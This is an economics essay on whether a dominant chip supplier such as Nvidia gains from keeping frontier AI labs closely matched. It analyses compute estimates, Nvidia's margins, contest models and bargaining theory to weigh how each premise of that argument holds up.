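# How a Dominant Chip Supplier's Incentives Affect the Race Between Frontier AI Labs

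## The chip supplier, the labs and the argument in four premises

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). These labs compete with one another, and all of them need compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. In practice, this is mostly specialised chips in data centres. Nvidia, an American company, sells more than half of the world's supply of these chips. Such a company is a dominant supplier if it can keep its price well above cost because buyers have few good substitutes.

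Nvidia can profit from the race between the labs whichever lab wins. It may profit most when the race stays close, which would give it a reason to help labs that fall behind. If close races also lead labs to skimp on safety, Nvidia's commercial interest would be a problem for everyone else. Whether any of this is true depends on how the industry is structured.

### From chip to model

Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and a few other companies supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor. Assemblers, many of them Taiwanese, build the chips into servers. Cloud companies install the servers in data centres and rent them out, and labs train models on them.

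*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among some 9,700 organisations. In the paper, one organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. So TSMC is upstream of Nvidia, and Nvidia is upstream of OpenAI. The paper also warns that the supply chain is more a network than a chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and owns a frontier lab. Some suppliers, including Nvidia, invest in their own customers, so money can flow in a circle.

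In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia separates direct customers, such as assemblers, distributors, cloud companies and some AI developers, from indirect customers, who buy its products through the direct ones. Several labs buy few chips either way. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' chips. SpaceXAI has large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and has agreed to rent one and part of another to its competitor Anthropic.

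Far fewer companies own AI compute than use it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A supplier that wanted to favour one lab would often have to go through a cloud company, which has its own interests and could keep a discount for itself.

### Why frontier models take so much compute

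Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, until it predicts its training data well. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. It needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of account, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. One H100 would therefore take about 950 years, and ten thousand of them, working together without mishap, about five weeks.

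Before that run, a lab carries out many smaller experiments to find out what is worth training at full size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 on such experiments, not on final runs. After training, the lab has to run the model for its users, which is called inference. Each token takes roughly 2 × N operations, which is trivial for one user but adds up when about a billion people use the model. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and the other half to inference. Its estimates of the five labs' compute in December 2025, in H100 equivalents, are as follows.

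| Lab | Compute in use (median) | 90% interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Own data centres |

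OpenAI's total grew about seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget.

The labs are only part of the chip market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20%. The rest serves smaller developers, recommendation systems, open models and other uses. But OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry, so the race between labs probably matters more to a chip supplier's income each year.

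### Nvidia's position in figures

For the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 74.8%. For the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) had reported revenue of $96.2 billion, data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion and a gross margin of 75.0%.

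A margin of 75% means that goods which cost $25 to produce sell for $100. This margin excludes research costs, which a chip designer also has to recover, but Nvidia still kept $77.5 billion, or 67%, of the October quarter's revenue after all operating expenses. The 75% margin may decline somewhat. A secwatch.observer summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), gives a forecast of 71 to 72% for the following quarter, and Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year.

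Voronoi's *Ranked* estimates that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the compute shipped by the five largest vendors. Google came second with 976,000, followed by AMD, Amazon and Huawei with far less. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, also puts Nvidia's share above 60%. Both estimates measure computing power, not dollars or numbers of chips, and the conversion to H100 equivalents uses each chip's peak speed, which a working data centre does not reach.

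A few large customers account for much of Nvidia's revenue. In the July quarter one direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue, and over the half-year three accounted for 16%, 15% and 13%. Five customers owed 70% of the money Nvidia was due on outstanding bills. These direct customers may not be the final buyers, since some may be assemblers that build servers for other companies. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan paid Nvidia $27 billion in that quarter, but Nvidia's *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came ultimately from buyers in the United States and Europe. The filings do not name the large customers, and an outsider cannot work out from them how much any one lab is worth to Nvidia.

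### CUDA and the cost of leaving

Nvidia's chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which the company first sold for video games. In 2007 it released CUDA, software that lets programmers use these chips for other kinds of arithmetic and that runs only on Nvidia's hardware. CUDA consists of extensions to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the chip, and a large set of libraries that Nvidia's engineers have tuned over many years. One library multiplies matrices, another handles the standard operations of neural networks, and another moves data among the thousands of chips in a cluster.

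Most AI researchers don't use Nvidia's software directly. They write in PyTorch, an open-source framework that calls Nvidia's libraries, and in principle they can run PyTorch on another maker's chip instead. Switching is harder for a frontier lab because its engineers write their own low-level programs, called kernels, to get more speed out of each chip, and they tune these to the memory and timing of particular Nvidia chips. To switch, the lab must rewrite and retune the kernels, then find out why a training run that was stable on the old chips goes wrong on the new ones.

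Invented numbers show how CUDA can keep a lab from switching suppliers. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia compute and a rival offers the same compute for 15% less, a saving of $1.5 billion. If switching takes 300 engineers a year, at $1 million each, it costs $0.3 billion and is worthwhile. But if it also delays the next model by three months, and each month of delay costs $0.5 billion in sales, the total rises to $1.8 billion, which exceeds the saving, so the lab stays with Nvidia. Since a delay hurts more when a competitor is just behind, CUDA may discourage switching more in a close race.

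However, the cost of moving is largely a one-off, so a lab that expects to buy chips for many years can spread it over that time. The cost also falls as AI systems get better at rewriting code, and the labs are working on that improvement.

### Market power and shortage

A seller may earn a margin of 75% because it faces no serious competitor, or because the factories cannot make enough for everyone and buyers bid the price up. The margin alone is therefore not proof of market power.

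Let the price of a chip be P = 140 − Q, where Q is the number sold, and let each chip cost 20 to make. A single seller with ample factories maximizes its profit, (P − 20) × Q, by selling 60 chips at 80 each, a margin of 75%. If many competing sellers replace it and their factories can make only 60 chips in total, buyers bid the price up to 80 and the margin is again 75%. Someone looking only at the sellers' accounts couldn't tell the two markets apart. But if the factories grow enough to make 90 chips, the competing sellers make all 90 and the price falls to 50, whereas a single seller would still make 60 and charge 80.

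Nvidia's case has signs of both scarcity and monopoly power. In its July filing, the company acknowledges supply constraints, and Epoch AI describes tight supply and a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of renting GPUs during 2026. Nvidia has also been trying to ease the shortage by raising its commitments to suppliers, from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. A monopolist typically restricts output, but one whose market doubles every year will expand too. Nvidia's margin stayed between 73 and 75% while its revenue doubled. That would be odd if scarcity alone had set the price, but demand was growing at the same time and the two effects are hard to separate.

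If Nvidia already sells every chip it can get made, a closer race can raise the price but not the number of chips it sells this year. The cost of helping a laggard (a lab that trails the leader in capability) also depends on supply. With spare capacity, a free chip costs the supplier only what it costs to make, roughly a quarter of the price, but in a shortage it costs the full price that another buyer would have paid. If buyers are queuing, however, the supplier can move the laggard to the front at the ordinary price, which costs it almost nothing and is very hard for outsiders to see.

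### Closeness and intensity

Race closeness is how small the capability gap is between the leading labs. Race intensity is how much of their resources the labs put into getting ahead sooner, rather than into safety or other uses. People who call a race "tight" or "heated" tend to conflate the two.

Suppose labs A and B have $10 billion each, and A is two months ahead. Both spend $9 billion on getting ahead. A new law then requires each to spend $3 billion on testing, which leaves $7 billion for the race. Both slow down by about the same amount, so A is still two months ahead. Intensity has fallen from 90% to 70%, but closeness has not changed. Now suppose instead that A is ten months ahead and B's investors become alarmed, so B raises the share of its money that it spends on the race from 70% to 95%. The race is immediately more intense, but it will become closer only later, and only if B's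 efforts succeed.

How close the labs are in the race depends on more than how evenly compute is divided among them. A lab with fewer chips may have better researchers or methods, and Epoch AI cautions that the five labs with the most compute do not necessarily have the best models.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument runs:

1. One supplier controls an input that frontier labs cannot do without.
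2. The supplier earns more when the labs are close in capability than when one of them is far ahead.
3. The supplier can help laggards, and finds it worth the cost.
4. Closer races lead labs to do less for safety.

Therefore a dominant chip supplier has reason to keep the race close, and in doing so makes AI development less safe.

A little notation shows what the argument requires. Write g for the gap between leader and laggard and π(g) for the supplier's profit. Premise 2 is that π falls as g grows. Premise 3 is that some available form of help would shrink the gap from g to a smaller g′ at a cost k, where

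π(g′) − π(g) > k.

A supplier might well prefer a close race and still do nothing about it, because helping would cost it more than a close race is worth. If premise 3 alone fails, close races are still dangerous, but the supplier is not keeping them close on purpose. If premise 4 alone fails, the supplier's conduct may interest competition authorities but gives no special reason for alarm about safety.

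The claim that one supplier controls an indispensable input would be false if labs could train leading models on other companies' chips without much extra cost or delay. It would also be false if other companies in the supply chain held that control. TSMC and the memory makers limit how many chips Nvidia can sell, and cloud companies allocate a good part of those chips among the labs.

The claim about earnings would be false if a runaway leader bought as much compute, at as high a price, as several matched labs together. In August 2026 Jensen Huang, who has since stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026), said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" and that there were now "multiple frontier labs scaling in parallel". Nvidia's revenue doubled over that year. This doesn't settle the question,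 because labs can become more numerous or richer without becoming more closely matched. The growth would support the premise only if closer matching itself raised earnings, with the number and wealth of the labs held constant.

Help for laggards might fail because a cloud company keeps the benefit, or because the laggard is short of good researchers rather than chips. The supplier's motive also matters. Propping up a laggard means giving it chips, money or terms that the supplier would not offer if it ignored the effect on competition between labs. Selling to a struggling lab because it pays the full price on time does not count. If every favour to a laggard made sense as an ordinary sale or investment, premise 3 would not be needed to explain any of them.

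On safety, the premise would be false if labs decided how much to spend for reasons unrelated to the gap between them, such as the law, customer demands or the convictions of their staff. It would also be false if a lab with a long lead used it only to go faster, because the argument assumes that a leader will use some of its lead to be more cautious.

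## Why closely matched labs may buy more compute

Contest models, in which rivals spend to raise their chance of winning a prize and do not recover what they spend, give some support to the premise that a chip supplier earns more when labs are close in capability. In these models, a lab that is far ahead can expect to win without much effort, and one that is far behind sees little point in trying, so both buy fewer chips than they would in an even race. The size of this effect and the supplier's ability to profit from it depend on several assumptions that the chip market only partly meets.

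### Two labs and one prize

The standard contest model is a kind of lottery, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Two labs compete for a prize worth V, say the profits from having the leading model. Lab i buys xᵢ chips at price r. Its productivity, aᵢ, is the performance it gets out of each chip, which is higher if it has better researchers or methods. Lab 1 then wins with probability

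p₁ = a₁x₁ / (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂).

Lab 1 chooses x₁ to maximise V × p₁ − r × x₁. It therefore keeps buying until one more chip would add exactly as much to its expected prize as the chip costs:

V a₁a₂x₂ / (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)² = r.

Lab 2 faces the same condition with x₁ in place of x₂ in the numerator. Both conditions can hold only if x₁ = x₂. Putting that back in, each lab spends V a₁a₂ / (a₁ + a₂)², and the supplier takes in

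R = 2V a₁a₂ / (a₁ + a₂)².

If one lab is four times as productive as the other, R is 2V × 4/25, or 0.32V. If they are equally productive, R is 0.5V, which is 56% more.

In this model, the two labs buy the same number of chips however unequal they are. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) notes that contest theorists call this the homogeneity paradox. Each chip does more for the leader, but the leader is already likely to win and has less to gain from another one, and these two effects cancel. Each lab spends V × p × (1 − p), where p is its chance of winning. That comes to 0.25V at even odds, 0.16V at 80 to 20 and 0.09V at 90 to 10.

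This curve is flat near its peak. Compared with equally productive labs, a productivity ratio of 1.5 to 1 reduces the supplier's earnings by only 4%, a ratio of 2 to 1 by 11%, and a ratio of 10 to 1 by 67%. The supplier therefore has good reason to worry about one lab pulling far ahead, but hardly any reason to even out labs that are already close.

The leading labs may already be closely matched. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. These ratings reflect users' preferences, not a lab's chance of winning any particular prize, and they leave out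 unreleased models. But if they are even roughly right about how close the labs are, Nvidia would now gain little from an even closer race.

The formula gives the same revenue whichever lab is ahead. This fits the data company PitchBook's view, reported in Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026), that Nvidia invests in several labs because it doesn't care which one wins as long as they buy its chips. A supplier like this can still care a great deal about how far ahead the leading lab is.

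### Charging the leader more, or the laggard less

So far both labs have paid the same price. If the leader is four times as productive and the supplier instead charges it 4r and the laggard r, a dollar buys both labs the same performance. Each then has an even chance of winning and spends 0.25V, so the supplier again takes in 0.5V. The leader buys 0.0625V/r chips and the laggard 0.25V/r, for a total of 0.3125V/r, slightly fewer than the 0.32V/r they bought at a single price.

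The leader's performance, a₁x₁, meanwhile falls from 0.64V/r to 0.25V/r, while the laggard's rises only from 0.16V/r to 0.25V/r. The race is now exactly even and the supplier's revenue is higher, but the best model is 61% worse than it would have been.

A discount for the lagging lab also closes the gap, but the results for the frontier and the supplier are very different. The table assumes a chip costs r/4 to make, in line with Nvidia's margin of about 75%.

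| Prices | Leader's chance of winning | Revenue | Chips sold | Supplier's profit | Leader's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay r | 80% | 0.32V | 0.32V/r | 0.24V | 0.64V/r |
| Leader pays 4r, laggard r | 50% | 0.50V | 0.31V/r | 0.42V | 0.25V/r |
| Leader pays r, laggard r/2 | 67% | 0.44V | 0.67V/r | 0.28V | 0.89V/r |
| Leader pays r, laggard r/4 | 50% | 0.50V | 1.25V/r | 0.19V | 1.00V/r |

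Selling to the laggard at half price raises the supplier's profit by about a sixth. Making the race even requires selling to the laggard at cost, which leaves the supplier worse off than offering no discount. Discounts also speed up progress at the frontier, because the laggard's purchases push the leader to buy more compute.

Which of these a supplier can do depends on what limits its prices. The Tullock model helps little here because total spending in it does not depend on the price, r. If the price doubles, the labs buy half as many chips, so a supplier with any production costs would raise its price without limit and sell almost nothing. In reality, the labs' alternatives and bargaining power hold the price down. If rival chips keep the leader from paying more than r, the supplier can offer the discounts but cannot impose the surcharge, so it would want a closer race but not an even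 one.

Different prices also give labs a reason to resell compute. A laggard that pays r could rent its chips to a leader that pays 4r, and both would be better off. Such a deal is plausible, since SpaceXAI already rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. The supplier would need to forbid these deals by contract or give the discount in a form that the laggard can't pass on.

Giving the laggard free chips works less well than selling it chips at a discount. Suppose the laggard had planned to buy 0.16V/r chips and the supplier gives it 0.1V/r. The laggard will then buy only 0.06V/r and end up with as many as it had planned. The leader has no reason to change its plans either, so the gift costs the supplier 0.1V in sales without changing the race. Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, prove a general version of this result. For any contest with head starts, there is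 one without them that gives each contestant the same chance of winning as before and draws out more effort. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) gives the same reason, that a head start partly replaces the contestant's own investment. A gift would, however, add to the stock of a lab that has run out of money, because that lab isn't buying as many chips as it would like.

### More than two labs

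With n equally productive labs, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and the supplier takes in

R = V(n − 1)/n.

The total is 0.5V for two labs, 0.67V for three, 0.75V for four and 0.8V for five. Each lab buys less as the field grows, but the total still rises, though each new lab adds less than the one before. Going from two equal labs to five raises the total by 60%. More labs alone therefore cannot explain why Nvidia's revenue doubled within a year, even if every buyer had been a frontier lab. The prize must also have grown, or other customers must have bought more.

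These figures assume that all labs commit at the same time. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), three contestants who move one after another, each seeing the earlier moves, spend a total of 0.79V, more than four who move simultaneously. A supplier may therefore gain when labs announce their data centres early and publicly.

When three or more unequal labs compete, the weakest may give up, which cannot happen with only two. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the formula for any number of contestants. If three labs have productivities of 4, 4 and 1, the third buys no chips, because against two such rivals a lab needs a productivity above 2 before its first chip is worth the price. The supplier earns 0.5V from the other two. If the third lab's productivity rises to 3, it enters with a 20% chance of winning, and the supplier's revenue rises to 0.64V. If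 its productivity rises only to 2, the supplier gains nothing. Helping a lab far below the threshold therefore raises the supplier's revenue only if the help is large, while a little help could be enough for a lab just below it.

Fu and Wu confirm the usual advice that, with two contestants, total effort is highest when each is equally likely to win. With three or more who value the prize differently, they find that an organiser who wants the most total effort should keep at least three in the running and give none more than a 50% chance of winning, but need not equalise their chances. The strongest contestant may even be the least likely to win. If all labs value the prize equally, as assumed here, equal chances remain best for the supplier.

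### When the best lab almost always wins

In a lottery, a lab with a fifth of the total performance wins a fifth of the time. A race to build the best AI model may favor the leader more. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni et al., 2021) describes the general Tullock contest, which raises each contestant's effort to a power τ before comparing the results. The lottery has τ = 1. As τ grows, small differences in effort affect the odds more, and in the limit the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins and the losers cannot recover theirs.

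In an all-pay auction between two labs, neither can settle on a fixed amount to spend, because the other could always spend slightly more, so each picks its spending at random from a range. The supplier's average revenue is V × a₂/a₁, where V is the value of the prize and a₁ and a₂ are the productivities of the leader and its rival. Equally productive labs spend the full value of the prize on average, while labs with productivities of 4 and 1 spend a quarter of it. The supplier therefore earns four times as much from the even race as from the uneven one, compared with about one and a half times as much in the lottery. A supplier gains more from keeping the race close when the lab with the best result is more certain to win.

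*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the race between frontier labs with a different formula, the logit contest, in which labs compete on arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest's sensitivity to a lead. If κ is 0.35, a four-month lead gives odds of about 4 to 1. An extra month is then worth κ × p × (1 − p) × V, or 0.056V, compared with 0.088V in a tie. The incentive to hurry is again strongest at even odds, so the result does not depend on the lottery formula.

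When the highest bidder wins and the losers still pay, a strong leader can also reduce the total collected. In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) studied lobbyists who compete for a political favour in this kind of contest, called an all-pay auction. They found that a politician who wants the largest payments may do best to exclude the lobbyists who value the favour most, because their presence discourages the others from bidding.

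The same argument applies to labs with productivities of 4, 1 and 0.9. If the supplier is willing to sell to all three, the weakest stays out and the supplier earns 0.25V. If it refuses to sell to the leader, the other two are nearly equal and together spend 0.9V. To do this on purpose, the supplier would have to know the labs' strengths. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* points out that the formula of Baye and colleagues assumes the buyers' valuations are common knowledge.

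A chip supplier in the Tullock model can have a reason to shut out the leading lab, even though Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that excluding a lobbyist from a lottery does not raise total lobbying expenditure. Fang's lobbyists differ in how much they value the prize, whereas these labs value it equally and differ in what they can do with a chip. With productivities of 4, 1 and 0.9, excluding the leader lowers the labs' combined performance from 0.85V/r to 0.47V/r, as Fang's result implies, but raises their spending on chips from 0.35V to 0.50V, because the leader needed so few chips for its performance. A real supplier would probably still not exclude the leader, if only because the leader could buy from another chipmaker.

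### Does a lead really discourage effort?

Evidence from actual contests supports half of the theory. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) analysed 4,776 professional darts matches. The draw pairs stronger and weaker players partly at random, and neither player can interfere with the other's throws. When the gap in ability was one standard deviation wider, the weaker player's average score for three darts fell by about 0.75 points, a substantial drop given that opponents typically differed by 5 points. But the stronger player did not slacken and improved by about 0.25 points, mostly in the first half of the match. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may choke under pressure when a match is close, or try harder for fear of losing to a much weaker opponent.

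Darts players cannot buy performance, so the study provides little evidence about the size of any effect on chip sales. It does cast doubt on the idea that leaders ease off, but a leader that did not ease off would not necessarily be good for the supplier. In the example with productivities of 4 and 1, if the leader kept spending 0.25V, as it would in a tie, the laggard would have no reason to buy any chips, and the supplier would earn 0.25V instead of 0.32V.

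A more basic objection is that in the Tullock model, every chip the leader adds makes the laggard's next chip less useful. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this suppression and show that the model's formula produces it whatever numbers are used. They propose another formula that also allows empowerment, where the leader's effort makes the laggard's more effective. In their example of research and development, the leader's work shuts the other firm out if strong patents protect a discovery. But if knowledge leaks through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs, the leader's work helps the other firm, and a firm that falls behind responds by investing more.

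Frontier labs fit both descriptions, because they keep their newest methods secret, but researchers move between them and anyone can study a released model. To the extent that knowledge leaks, a gap between labs should cost the supplier less than the Tullock model implies, because the leader's spending keeps it worthwhile for the laggard to spend.

Making a lead more decisive does not always increase spending either. In one example from Sorokin and Matros, each side's effort is 0.25 without suppression or empowerment, rises to 0.5 as suppression grows, and then falls again as the contestants start to randomise. Both sides have equal costs in these calculations, so the results compare kinds of contest and do not measure what an existing gap between labs would cost a supplier.

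### When chips are scarce

Everything above assumes the supplier can make as many chips as the labs want at the going price. Suppose instead there are only a million chips and the prize is $100 billion. Labs with productivities of 4 and 1 spend $32 billion between them, so the price settles at $32,000 a chip. If the laggard catches up in productivity, the two labs spend $50 billion and the price rises to $50,000. Each lab still has half of the chips, and the leader's model is no better than before. Since the supplier's costs have not changed, the extra $18 billion is all profit.

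If the supplier closes the gap through its prices, the leader loses chips. To even the odds, the laggard must have 800,000 chips at about $31,000 each and the leader 200,000 at about $125,000 each, which reduces the leader's performance by 60%. With ample supply, a discount for the laggard could speed up frontier progress, but with a fixed stock, more chips for the laggard means fewer for other buyers.

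The chips a lab gains need not come from the leader, because the labs are only part of the chip market. Suppose other customers spend a fixed $50 billion on the same million chips. If the labs' spending rises from $32 billion to $50 billion, the price rises by 22%, from $82,000 to $100,000, and the labs' share of the chips rises from 39% to 50%. In this example, a closer race gives the labs more compute and leaves other customers with less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* goes further and assumes that a new lab does not change the compute of existing ones. This is reasonable in the long run, when factories can expand, but not during a shortage.

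When chips are scarce, a supplier can also favour a lab by serving it first. ProMarket argues that such decisions matter for competition when demand for high-end chips exceeds supply, but adds that there is no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured the companies it invests in. Serving a trailing lab first would be profitable only if the closer race let the supplier charge more later.

### When the prize is not fixed

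Labs with nearly identical models may undercut one another's prices until little profit is left, so a close race can shrink the prize. In the lottery with productivities of 4 and 1, making the labs equally productive raises the supplier's share of the prize from 0.32 to 0.5. If this also shrinks the prize by more than 36%, the supplier earns less than before.

Whether that happens depends on how the labs compete. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) model a company that provides an AI model and two competing firms that adapt it and sell the result. These companies are one step further down the supply chain than Nvidia and the labs. In the model, policies that increase competition on quality always raise the provider's profit and lower the two firms' profits, while policies that increase competition on price can have the opposite effect. By analogy,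 a chip supplier should benefit when labs compete harder on model quality but may lose when they compete harder on price.

The prize may also grow with the capability of the best model. If so, a surcharge that cuts the leader's performance by 61% would look much less attractive to the supplier, since a fall of more than 36% in the prize would eliminate the gain.

Research on contests whose organiser cares about the winning entry rather than total effort supports the same conclusion. Fu and Wu find that such an organiser should keep only the two strongest contestants and let the stronger one win more often. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) also finds that two finalists maximise the highest individual effort, whereas maximising total effort requires a longer shortlist when there are many entrants. *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues,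 2023) finds that levelling the playing field always maximises total effort, but that an organiser who wants the most effort from the winner may do better to inform only one contestant about the prize and tilt the scoring towards the other. *Incentivizing R&D* (Fu, Lu and Lu, 2012) finds that a sponsor who wants the best product should subsidise the underdog under some conditions and back the favourite as a "national champion" under others.

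Suppose the supplier helps the leader double its productivity from 4 to 8, while the laggard stays at 1. The supplier's share of the prize falls from 0.32 to about 0.20, so the supplier gains only if the prize grows by more than 62%. That is a lot for an ordinary product, but perhaps not for AI. OpenAI's planned spending on compute tripled between 2025 and 2026. If better models drive such growth, Nvidia may gain more from a fast leader than from an even race.

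## How a supplier bargains with labs, and when it prefers one strong buyer

Contest models predict how much labs would spend on chips at a given price, but buyers and sellers usually negotiate the price of very large orders. In those negotiations, a lagging lab can be useful to the supplier even if it buys no chips, because the supplier could sell to it if the leader refused to pay. This gives the supplier another reason to want a close race, but the reason is weaker than it seems, and a supplier with enough bargaining power may prefer a single strong lab.

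### Dividing the gains from a deal

Suppose a supplier has one batch of chips, from which a lab could make a profit of 80 before paying for them. For simplicity, assume the chips cost nothing to make. Any price between 0 and 80 leaves both sides better off than no deal, so something else must determine the price within that range.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that depends on each party's fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Let v be the value of the chips to the lab, p the price, and dₛ and dₗ the fallbacks of the supplier and the lab. Nash's rule picks the price that maximises the product of the two parties' gains from the deal:

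(p − dₛ) × (v − p − dₗ).

The two gains always add up to v − dₛ − dₗ, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The price is therefore

p = dₛ + ½(v − dₛ − dₗ).

Each side gets its fallback plus half of whatever the deal adds. If the supplier has no other buyer and the lab has no other source of chips, both fallbacks are zero and the price is 40. Rasmusen's intuition for the even split is that the side with the bigger share loses more if the talks break down, so it has less reason to be tough.

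Ordinary haggling leads to nearly the same price. Suppose the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ, a number below 1. Whoever makes an offer keeps a share x. The other side could refuse and get x for itself one round later, which is worth δx now, so the offer leaves it exactly that much. Hence 1 − x = δx, and x = 1/(1 + δ). If a round of delay reduces the value by 10%, the side that makes the first offer gets 52.6%. If it reduces the value by 1%, that side gets 50.3%. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the outcome approaches Nash's rule as the pressure to reach a quick agreement becomes negligible, provided the formula uses the right fallbacks.

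If delay hurts one side more, that side gets a smaller share. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a limiting case in which each side's share is proportional to how much the other side loses by waiting. If the lab loses twice as much as the supplier, the supplier gets two-thirds of the 80, or about 53. A lab whose rival is just behind probably loses more by waiting, so a close race could raise the price even if the rival never bids for the chips. But unsold chips lose value as newer ones come out, so the supplier has reason to hurry too.

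Economists often represent the supplier's bargaining power with a single number, φ. The supplier gets what it would earn without a deal plus a share φ of what the deal adds, and the lab gets the rest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) applies this approach to a company that provides an AI model and negotiates access fees with competing firms that build on it.

### What a laggard is worth in the talks

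A second, lagging lab could make 60 from the same batch if it were the only buyer. If the supplier had to sell to this lab, they would split the 60 equally, 30 each. How much this raises the price the leader pays depends on how the supplier can use the lagging lab in bargaining.

In one case, an outside event, such as a new export rule or a crisis on the leader's board, could end the talks with the leader at any time. The supplier would then sell to the laggard for 30, so 30 is its fallback. The leader pays 30 + ½(80 − 30) = 55, which is 15 more than it would pay without the laggard. The price is the same if the supplier can earn money from the laggard during the talks, for example by renting it the chips month by month on terms equivalent to 30 for the whole batch.

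But suppose the talks can break down only if the supplier walks away, and that it earns nothing while they continue. It could threaten to sell to the laggard unless the leader pays 55. The leader knows that selling to the laggard would bring the supplier only 30, while continuing to negotiate would bring it 40, so the threat isn't credible and the price stays at 40. The laggard would affect the price only if it were willing to pay more than 40, in which case the leader would match its offer.

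The supplier does best if it can make the labs bid against each other. The laggard will bid up to 60, so the leader has to pay about 60 to get the chips.

| Role of the laggard | Leader's price | Laggard's worth to the supplier | Effect on the price if the laggard's value rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laggard | 40 | – | – |
| Buyer if the talks collapse | 55 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Buyer if the supplier walks away | 40 | 0 | 0 |
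| Rival bidder | 60 | 20 | 1 |

The supplier would pay at most 15, 0 or 20 to keep the laggard viable for one such deal. For a given amount of help, the last column matters more. Suppose the supplier can spend 5 to raise the chips' value to the laggard from 60 to 70. If the labs bid against each other, the leader's price rises by 10 and the supplier gains 5 overall. If the laggard matters only when the talks collapse, the price rises by 2.5 and the supplier loses 2.5. Repeated deals would increase these sums, but only if the laggard stayed viable without further help.

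Many economic models have used the best alternative buyer as the fallback in Nash's formula, which gives 55. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared that method with the prediction that an alternative doesn't matter unless the bargainer would actually take it. The second prediction, which gives 40 here, performed well by comparison. Arguments that a chip supplier benefits from having a second lab to turn to may therefore overstate the benefit, unless the labs actually bid against each other or there is a real risk that the talks collapse.

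A second buyer raises the price only under certain conditions. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues compare a seller who names a price to both buyers at once with one who telephones them one at a time. Naming a price to both gets the seller close to the weaker buyer's value, while a seller who telephones does no better than if the weaker buyer did not exist, despite being able to hang up and call the other. Even when both buyers hear every offer, the weaker one has no effect on the price if it values the goods at less than half of what the stronger one does. A laggard that could make only 35 from the chips would leave the price at 40, and raising its value to 39 would not change that.

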